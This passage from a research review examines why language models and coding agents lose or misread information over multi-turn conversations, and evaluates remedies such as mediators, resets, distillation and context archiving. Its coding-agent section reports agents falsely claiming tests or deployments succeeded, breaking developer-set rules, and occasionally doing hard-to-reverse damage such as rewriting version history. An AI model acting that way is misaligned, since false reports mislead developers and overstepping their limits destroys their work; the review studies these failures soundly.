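Later studies of chatbot users mostly count a different problem, requests that lack a detail the user has never given.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, had a language model classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a collection that volunteers wrote to help train chatbots. The model labeled more than 23% (over 25%, according to the paper's conclusion) as critically underspecified, meaning that they lacked a fact without which it would be difficult to give a good answer. One example asks for places to park near 72nd Street without naming the city. Laban and Hayashi cite this study as confirmation that underspecified instructions are common, so the argument that sharded conversations are realistic depends partly on these 600 requests.

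*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label 500 requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found a much higher share underspecified, more than 75%. Its definition was broader, covering any request that "lacks the detail required to give a concrete answer". It also found that 75% of the requests had more than one valid answer, so the label probably includes many open-ended requests, such as one for a poem, where any sensible choice would do. Herlihy and colleagues put minor gaps that don't prevent a good answer in a separate category. The samples also differ, but the definitions probably explain most of the difference between 23% and 75%.

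The studies agree more on how models respond. GPT-4 usually answered directly, even when Herlihy and colleagues rated the request as critically underspecified. In their artificial requests for recommendations, its direct answers were longest when the requests were vaguest.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, without special instructions, asked a question in response to only about 2% of deliberately vague requests. Two human annotators thought a question was warranted for at least 96% of a sample of 100. But the annotators saw the complete request next to the vague one, which makes a gap easy to notice, so a person who saw only the vague version might have asked less often. The 2% figure is also a benchmark result for one fairly small model, not a rate from actual use.

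### Corrections and restarts

Chat logs also give some idea of how often users have to correct a model or repeat a request. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, had GPT-4o-mini label messages from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. It classified 18% of user messages as repairs, where the user corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), and another 5% as restarts, where the user rewords an earlier request. But the paper later reports that restarts, at 10.7% of sessions, are more common than repairs, so the 18% and 5% may be swapped.

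A restart is a new session that begins by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. The 10.7% comes from WildChat users with several conversations. Anyone studying each session separately would miss these failures, because the first session simply ends.

The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but this compares assistants with users. Human assistants in MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, yet their users had to make repairs in just 3% of messages.

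The human assistants probably got the missing details by asking follow-up questions, which they did much more often than the chatbots. The researchers who checked the labels often disagreed at first about whether a question was a follow-up or a clarification. The chatbots wrote more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks in MultiWOZ are also different, so the assistants' behavior doesn't explain the whole gap in repairs.

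Users are also more likely to correct or reword a request when they have just done so. In WildChat, they did this at the first opportunity in 12% of conversations, but after one correction or rewording, the chance that the next user message would be another was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as early failures compounding, much as in the sharding experiments. It could equally mean that some requests are hard and need several corrections, and it isn't possible to tell from the logs which explanation is right.

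### Complaints to coding agents

The best evidence from deployed agents comes from software development. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass rejected nearly half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

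GPT-5.4 then labeled the causes. An episode can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | All episodes (%) | Agent in a code editor (%) | Agent on the command line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't follow a clear instruction | 36.5 | 30.0 | 48.5 |
| Can't be determined | 26.9 | 29.0 | 22.9 |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.4 | 17.7 | 11.2 |
| Acted before checking the project | 11.1 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
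| Did more than the developer asked | 9.5 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Lost earlier context | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Put its own defaults first | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Lost context means that the agent failed to carry forward something from an earlier turn, for example by going back to an old page design or deleting a file the developer had asked it to keep. It caused about 690 episodes (4.3%), or three or four for every 100 sessions. Underspecified instructions caused more than three times as many. In one of these, a developer asked for pagination and got a page that scrolled forever instead of numbered pages.

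The true share of lost context could be much higher. If a developer says early on not to touch the database and the agent changes it eight turns later, you can't tell from the log whether the agent had lost track of the rule or disregarded it. GPT-5.4 could reasonably have put such a case under "didn't follow a clear instruction", which Tang and colleagues treat as a residual category. They also have no separate category for instructions that are lost when the harness compresses a long history. Cause was also one of the hardest things to label. Two human experts agreed on it 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final verdict 72% of the time.

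Most of the sessions are too short to show much about the effect of distance. The median session has three user messages in an editor and five on the command line, so half of the editor sessions have no fourth turn. Lost context accounts for about the same share of complaints in both settings, although command-line sessions are longer. This suggests that distance does not have a strong effect, but the evidence is weak because the two settings also differ in their agents and tasks.

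### What the failures cost

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the agent did no damage to the system. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to undo in only 11 episodes. In one of these, for example, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so the first two figures are approximate.

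Tang and colleagues stress that, of the problems whose outcome appeared in the logs, the agent fixed 91.5% only after the developer objected. Their definition makes a high figure almost inevitable, because it excludes mistakes that the agent corrects before anyone complains.

Complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents are one likely reason, but developers also moved towards the command line, where complaints per message were already less than half as frequent. Violations of explicit constraints grew as a share of complaints in both settings, but this doesn't mean that agents broke more rules than before, because complaints became less frequent overall.

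Complaints about agents misreporting their own work also grew as a share of the total, and made up 22.6% overall. In more than a quarter of them, the agent also broke a rule the developer had set, for example by reporting a condition as met when a required file was missing. In other cases, an agent claimed that tests, uploads or a deployment had succeeded, but the next turn showed that they hadn't, so the developer had to reassess work that had seemed finished.

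### What the logs leave out

Researchers have to infer what users meant from what they wrote in the logs. The developer who objected to endless scrolling may have wanted numbered pages all along, or may have decided on them only after seeing the result. The developer left out information only in the first case. Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction once they see what an agent has produced.

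The count also misses many failures because developers can fix the code or undo a change without saying so. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide small coding errors more than broken rules. The measured rate also depends heavily on what counts as an objection. *SWE-chat* (2026), one of their two data sources, found that users push back in 41% of turns, but Tang and colleagues' stricter method found only about 5 episodes per 100 user messages on the command line.

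The people in the logs aren't typical either. The *SWE-chat* developers work on public projects and installed a program that records their sessions. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that they also have to commit the records to their project, which favors sessions that went well. The *AgentLogs* dataset covers 635,886 sessions from more than 40,000 popular repositories, nearly all with GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. It would be a good place to count lost instructions, but it doesn't yet include such a count.

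WildChat has similar problems. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), heavy users dominate it more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found so many automated prompts in the later data that it used only conversations from before September 2024. The 100,000 WildChat conversations in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mainly involve older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. That paper also excludes inputs too ambiguous to categorize, which may be some of the requests with the most missing information.

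### Simulated users and real ones

Because logs have these gaps, researchers often use simulated users, whose intentions they know exactly. Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that their simulated conversations don't represent real ones. They think losses in real conversations are probably larger than the ones they measured, because their simulated user never wanders off topic and eventually supplies every needed fact.

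That may be right, but real losses might also be smaller. This simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, while the repairs in the chat logs show that real users do, and an early objection could stop a model from building on its mistake.

Simulated users can also be unhelpful because they lack information a real person would have. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test of research assistants, the simulated user answers from a written description of its intent and replies "unknown" to anything the description doesn't cover. One clarifying question got no usable answer in roughly two thirds of 518 cases. Questions about the user's region failed 75% to 87% of the time, although a real person would nearly always know what city they live in. Such questions made up 14% of those Kimi asked and 50% of those Gemini asked, so this limitation could affect how the models rank.

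Herlihy and colleagues describe two opposite biases in their simulated user. It answers every question truthfully and never gives up on the conversation, which makes asking questions look more useful than it is. But it can't elaborate on a preference it has already stated, as a real person often could, which makes asking look less useful. The researchers don't know which bias is larger, but giving the same tasks to real and simulated users would show this, provided the real users wrote down what they wanted before they started.

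## Trials of remedies and what they say about the cause

The simplest remedy for an agent that overlooks earlier messages is to repeat them. If repetition restored normal scores, the cause would be that the facts were spread over several turns. If scores stayed below normal, something else in the conversation would have to be lowering them. Rewriting, retraining and managing the transcript change other things, so their results test other explanations.

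### Repeating what the user said

Laban and Hayashi tried two kinds of repetition on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In the first, the user adds a message restating every shard after the usual sharded conversation, which also gives the model an extra attempt. In the second, each new message restates all the shards so far.

| Condition | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
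| Shards joined in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One shard per turn, then a final recapitulation | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All shards so far restated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The final recapitulation recovers about half of what GPT-4o loses, and restating at every turn recovers 18%. A real system can't use the final recapitulation, because the last message can't be identified in advance. Restating at every turn avoids this problem but makes the user's messages longer. With six shards, they contain 21 shards' worth of text instead of six.

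The final recapitulation is still a useful experiment because its last message has the same content as the joined shards. If these conversations went like ordinary sharded ones, GPT-4o had failed about 41% of them before the recapitulation, and it then solved only 43% of those. It would have solved at least 78% of them if given the same shards together in a fresh conversation. This minimum assumes that every instruction it failed with joined shards was one it had also failed turn by turn.

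In those failures, the message the model was answering contained every fact, so distance can't explain them. The earlier conversation must have caused them. This fits the history-replacement experiments, where old replies did the most harm in conversations that had already gone wrong.

*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) adds labels to the conversation history at the last turn. A program compares each user message with a general description of the goal, such as "Calculate and give the final numerical answer". It marks messages with above-average relevance as confirmed and the rest as uncertain. Models did better with the labeled history than with the plain one in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks.

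The labels look unreliable. In the published example, a problem about a dance class, the messages labelled uncertain include the question and the statement that all the remaining students take hip-hop. The problem has no answer without them. Some of the gain may therefore come from presenting the user's messages again. The method also has the same weakness as the recapitulation, because using it requires knowing which turn is the last.

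### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Users can avoid that problem by deciding for themselves when to start over. Laban and Hayashi advise them to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then paste the result into a new conversation. Liu and colleagues automate this with a mediator, a second model that reads the transcript and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant answers that request without seeing the conversation.

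The mediator follows a short list of rules for a good rewrite, which another model writes after comparing failed sharded conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. Liu and colleagues used five examples from each task to produce the rules and removed those examples from the test. Putting the raw examples in the mediator's prompt instead worked about as well but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

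GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 53.6% to 73.9%, compared with 86.9% when it was given full instructions. Summaries of the conversation raised it only to 54.7%, and Mem0, which stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that remembering facts isn't enough and that the system has to infer what the user wants, which fits their intent-mismatch argument.

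The result rules out one kind of memory failure, the loss of facts from the model's context. The whole transcript was still there, so Mem0 had nothing to restore. But a model can also fail to look up a fact in its context, or find it and not apply it, and the test doesn't distinguish these two failures. Many people would call the first a memory failure too. The result is also weak evidence about long projects, where old text does drop out of the context and a memory system can help more.

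The mediator also makes two changes at once, and either could produce the gain. The assistant gets a complete request, and it no longer sees its own old replies. One of the learned rules is that the mediator should use only details from the user and ignore what the assistant said.

Joining the shards makes both changes without a mediator, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% this way in the original experiment. Its scores with full instructions were almost identical in the two studies, so pasting the user's messages into a new conversation might well score about ten points higher than using the mediator. The shards contain no information about the user's habits, so the main obstacle is probably not understanding how a particular person expresses things.

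This also suggests an explanation for the remaining 13-point gap between 73.9% and 86.9%. The wording of the shards accounts for perhaps two or three points. Most of the rest probably comes from the mediator, which may drop or misread details and which reads the same replies that misled the assistant.

The gain is also uneven across tasks. GPT-4o-mini improved by 40.2 points in Actions, from 45.5% to 85.7%, and by 13 to 16 points in each of the other three tasks. As with the replaced replies, the large gain in Actions may come mostly from how that task is scored. The mediator recovers 61% of the loss across all four tasks, and about half when Actions is excluded.

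### Starting again when the model is unsure

Rewriting at every turn is expensive and can introduce errors, so Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, do it only when the model seems confused. They measure confusion by entropy. If a model gives word $v$ the probability $P(v)$, the entropy of its choice is

$$H=-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

ERGO measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, using entropy, and averages this over all the tokens in a reply. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.06 when the model gives one token a 99% probability and another 1%, and 0.69 when it gives two tokens 50% each. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt, and a fresh copy of the model answers it. The conversation continues from there.

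Over five tasks, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 with ERGO, 51.4 in sharded conversations without it, and 79.2 with full instructions. But resets can't have produced the whole 24-point gain. GPT-4o reset once every 51 shards, and a question has about six, so at most 12% of the conversations contained a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the average would have risen by only 12 points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini also gained more than their resets could explain.

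Khalid and colleagues reused the sharded scores from the original experiment instead of running that condition themselves. Differences between the two set-ups, such as the choice of questions, may therefore account for at least half of GPT-4o's apparent gain.

The comparison of different triggers for Llama 3.1 8B is more useful because the set-up stays the same. In Database, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 40 points, compared with 26 for a reset every five shards, but the entropy trigger caused more than twice as many resets (96 against 44). In Actions, it caused fewer resets and still raised accuracy more, by 12.5 points against 8.5 for fixed resets and 4.5 for random ones. With 50 questions per task, these differences could be chance. The model seems to benefit from starting again, but it is less clear that entropy is a good guide to when to reset.

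### Training models to wait

If models fail because they answer too early, training them to wait should help. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning with two rewards. In some training conversations, the user reveals every shard, and the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In others, the user withholds one or more shards, and the model receives a reward of 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Rewarding only correct answers would encourage guessing, because the model would never be rewarded for waiting.

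Long conversations are hard to learn from at first because the model almost never answers correctly and so earns almost no reward. Training therefore starts with complete problems, moves on to problems split into two shards, and adds another shard whenever the model's recent average reward reaches a set fraction of what it earned on complete problems.

The model abstained in 73.4% of the cases where it should have, up from 33.5%. Li and colleagues also report that a measure they call performance decay improved from 62.6% to 75.1%. This is apparently the share of its single-message performance that the model keeps in conversation. These results support the idea that early answers do harm, but the model also practiced solving problems over several turns, which could raise its scores even if it answered just as early as before.

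These training conversations resemble the hotel request, where the agent must work out whether the user ever gave a date. A deployed agent would still need to ask for the missing date, because answering "Abstain" wouldn't help the user.

### Training models to answer as if they had seen one message

In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train only the final answer, not the earlier replies. They use two copies of the same model, a fixed teacher that receives the full instruction and a student that receives the finished sharded conversation, including its own earlier replies.

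The student writes an answer. At each token, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token, given the full instruction and the student's answer so far. Training then reduces the average difference between the two:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,\hat y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_0$ the teacher, $h$ the sharded conversation, $c$ the full instruction and $\hat y_{<t}$ the answer so far. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when both copies give the same probabilities, and large when the student favors a token to which the teacher gives a low probability. In the snowball problem, the student's old reply may lead it to write "three hours". The teacher's input does not include that reply, so the teacher gives "three" a low probability and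 the training pushes the student away from it.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on 6,000 math conversations and compared the result with other kinds of training.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Math, full (%) | Math, sharded (%) | Other five tasks, sharded (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Trained to imitate supplied answers | 93.3 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 91.3 | 74.8 | 34.9 |
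| Distilled from a 14-billion-parameter teacher | 92.3 | 69.9 | 47.9 |
| Distilled from a copy of itself | 90.2 | 82.5 | 49.8 |

Distilling a model from a copy of itself recovered about two thirds of the performance lost in math. The teacher had no knowledge beyond the student's, so this is good evidence that the model already had the ability and the facts. *Found in Conversation* reached the same conclusion with a similar method. Prompts helped less. Telling the original model to set its earlier work aside before answering raised its score to 72.8%, and telling it to wait until it had all the information raised it to 67.0%.

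The improvement on the other five tasks is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a general ability to rely on what the user said. But imitating supplied answers produced 9.2 of the 12.9 points without improving math at all. Much of the transfer may come from something simpler, such as learning to write out a complete answer at the end, which would help in function calling, one of the five tasks.

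In a separate test, Lin and colleagues measured how much a wrong earlier reply can reduce accuracy. They gave the original model complete math problems, but with a wrong solution already in the conversation as if the assistant had written it. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, a much bigger drop than sharding caused. The trained model scored 89.3%. No fact was missing or far away, so neither problem explains the drop. Because the planted solution was always wrong, the test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

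Training a model to disregard its earlier replies could hurt performance when those replies contain useful information. The model still scored 82.5% on a test that required information from an earlier assistant message. This is reassuring, but the test covers only one artificial situation.

### Finding the misunderstanding

Resetting a conversation discards good interpretations along with bad ones. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) introduced Loci, which tries to find and repair only the wrong interpretation. Loci keeps a list of the constraints the assistant has inferred from each exchange. In the paper's example, a user who wants a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, a departure before 6 p.m.

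Suppose the assistant has also recorded two constraints, a nonstop flight and a price under $300, and the user rejects the only flight that meets all three. Of the four remaining flights, two violate only the time constraint, one violates only the price constraint, and one violates both. Loci needs a prior estimate of how reliable each constraint is, say 90%. In the simplest version, it then scores each flight by multiplying together 0.9 for each constraint the flight meets and 0.1 for each one it violates.

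A flight with one violation gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the flight with two gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The weights add up to 0.252. The probability that a constraint is wrong is the share of the weight on flights that violate it:

$$\text{time: }\frac{0.081+0.081+0.009}{0.252}\approx 68\%\qquad \text{price: }\frac{0.081+0.009}{0.252}\approx 36\%$$

The probabilities add up to more than 100% because both constraints may be wrong. Loci deletes a constraint if its probability is above an upper threshold and asks the user about it if the probability is in a middle range. Otherwise it leaves the constraint alone.

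Morosini and colleagues tested this in games of Twenty Questions played by Llama 3.1 8B, where the misunderstandings arose naturally. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking the constraints one by one, latest first, and 41.8 for restarting. Loci also needed 41% fewer interactions than asking Llama to identify its own mistakes, when both methods checked each suspected mistake with the user. A model that misread an answer may misread it again when it looks for the error.

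Restarting looks so bad partly because it discards the user's answers along with the assistant's replies, whereas ERGO drops only the replies. In a test based on real service dialogues, where the assistant could ask directly for a missing detail such as the price range, restarting took only 3.2 interactions and Loci took 2.6.

Loci also needs a complete list of possible goals, a user who doesn't change their mind, and a clear rejection when the assistant is wrong. The simulated user in the sharding experiments never rejects anything, so the method wouldn't start there.

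### Keeping facts when the transcript is too long

The remedies so far concern conversations that fit easily into the context window. In long agent runs, old text must be removed, so a fact can be missing from the context altogether. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) presents VISTA, a system that lets the agent decide what to remove. VISTA adds a dashboard to the prompt that lists the size, age and status of each block of text, along with the remaining space. The agent can move a block into an archive, leaving a short summary and a file path in its place, and read the exact text again later.

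If the agent archives the first turn of the New York conversation under a summary that omits the date, it can still open the file and find 14 March.

Gemini 3 Flash solved 17 of LOCA-Bench's 75 long tasks with a standard agent program, 32 with Anthropic's Claude Code, and 38 with VISTA. VISTA also cost the least, at $0.93 per task, compared with $1.05 for Claude Code and $1.26 for the standard program.

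With the dashboard removed, the agent solved 28 tasks. It archived 255 blocks and reopened archives only 57 times, while the full system archived 69 blocks and reopened archives 105 times. Models are poor judges of how long their own context is. Without the dashboard, four models' median errors in estimating its total size ranged from 43% to 84%.

The case for recoverable archives is weaker on this test. The agent still solved 34 of 75 tasks when it couldn't reopen them, and the difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Of the 16 tasks that VISTA rescued through archiving, only half involved reopening an archive. In the others, making room was apparently enough. Reopening archives mattered more in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, where accuracy was 58.0% with this ability and 43.3% without it.

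With only 8,000 tokens of added material, VISTA and the standard program were nearly tied on LOCA-Bench, at 86.7% and 84.0%. The dashboard therefore helps when old evidence no longer fits in the context window or is hard to find among large tool results. It is unlikely to help much in short conversations, such as a four-turn exchange about a hotel.

### Tracking beliefs in place of a transcript

A more radical approach replaces the transcript with a belief state. Xu and Fekri store theirs as a graph of simple statements about objects, their attributes and past events. The program adds new statements after each observation and removes outdated ones. A person can read the graph and correct it, but if the program removes a statement by mistake, that fact is lost.

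*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, October 2026) stores the belief as vectors of numbers that nobody can read directly. One common vector represents what the agent has established, and several others represent competing hypotheses, each with a weight. If an agent is looking for a laptop and has already searched the dresser, the common vector should record that result, while the hypotheses might place the laptop on the bed, on the shelf or in the drawer.

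After each action, LAMB updates the belief in four steps:

1. Each hypothesis gives a probability $p_i$ for the outcome that the agent observed. LAMB takes the logarithm $\ell_i=\log p_i$ and subtracts the average over all hypotheses. The result is positive for hypotheses that predicted the outcome better than average.
2. A small network adds the action and observation to the common vector.
3. A second network updates each hypothesis, using the common vector, the observation and the score from the first step.
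4. A third network assigns new weights, which add up to one.

Suppose the agent finds the drawer empty. This outcome had a probability of 0.8 under the bed hypothesis and 0.2 under the drawer hypothesis. If these are the only two hypotheses, their scores are +0.69 and −0.69. An exact belief update would multiply the old weights by 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, so equal weights would become 0.8 and 0.2 after normalization. LAMB's networks instead learn how to respond to the scores, so the weights may differ from the correct probabilities.

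The language model then receives the belief as 12 artificial tokens, together with the current observation and its last action. This part of the prompt stays the same length however long the task lasts. The system learns to imitate expert actions and to predict facts about the true state of the simulated world. It needs access to that state only during training.

| Agent | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
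|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full history, no task training | 24.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, full history, trained on the tasks | 62.5 | 40.5 |
| PABU (written beliefs) | 86.5 | 61.5 |
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history, no task training | 97.5 | 72.5 |

Tracking beliefs added only 12.5 of the 30 points by which LAMB beat the trained full-history agent in ALFWorld. In an ablation, Ding and colleagues hid the belief from the language model, leaving it with no history except its last action. It still succeeded 80.0% of the time, 17.5 points more than the trained agent with the full history. Either the long transcript hurt this small model's performance, or LAMB's training was better in other ways.

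Gemini 3 Flash did best in ALFWorld with only the ordinary transcript. A capable model may not need a separate belief state in a simple simulated house, though LAMB did better in ScienceWorld.

LAMB did stop one kind of mistake, repeating an action that had recently failed. Such repeats made up 20% of PABU's actions in ALFWorld and none of LAMB's. LAMB also used about 4,000 input tokens per task, compared with 297,000 for the untrained full-history agent, partly because it finished in a third as many steps.

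### What the remedies cost and what they can lose

Each remedy has a cost, and most of them create a new way to lose a fact.

| Remedy | Extra cost | How a fact can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restating at every turn | Repeated text that grows with the square of the number of turns | The transcript fills the context window sooner |
| Mediator | A model call for every rewrite | The rewrite omits or changes it |
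| Reset triggered by entropy | Two model calls per reset | The rewrite omits it, or only a reply contained it |
| Distillation | Training, but nothing extra in use | The model disregards a useful reply |
| Loci | Questions to the user | The program deletes a correct constraint |
| VISTA | Up to about 340 tokens for the dashboard in one test, plus file reads | The agent deletes it or never reopens the archive |
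| LAMB | Training in a simulator that reveals the true state | The vectors fail to encode it |

Methods that keep only the user's messages are risky for agents. When an agent books a hotel, for example, the user supplies the travel dates, but the confirmation number comes from a tool and reaches the transcript through the agent's reply. After an ERGO reset, the agent would have to look up the number again before it could cancel the booking. The sharded tasks don't reveal this risk because the user supplies every fact. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that resets may discard critical context in more open conversations.

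### Whether any of this helps with distant turns

None of these trials used C³-Bench or WildToolBench, and their main results aren't broken down by how far back the needed fact was. The sharded conversations have about six short messages, and two are enough to cause most of the loss. Success on them is evidence that a remedy helps when information is spread over turns, but leaves untested whether it helps when the information is far back.

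Ding and colleagues tested whether a simple readout of LAMB's common vector could identify which of four things the agent had seen at a certain place. Its accuracy was 99.5% immediately afterwards and 98.4% eight steps later. The same kind of readout fell from 78.1% to 42.2% for a full transcript, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had averaged the whole transcript into one vector, while a language model can still read the original words. The test also doesn't show that the agent uses what it retains.

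Xu and colleagues varied the size of the context window on BrowseComp-Plus. VISTA's advantage over the standard agent was largest at intermediate sizes, where the standard agent often lost its early evidence, and shrank when the window was large enough to hold that evidence. In this test, losing the text mattered more than having it far back in the context.

Rerunning C³-Bench with the user's earlier messages repeated just before the final request would be an easy, direct test of whether distance causes the long-range gap. If it does, long-range items should improve more than other items from the same rounds. If both improve equally, the gap must have another cause.
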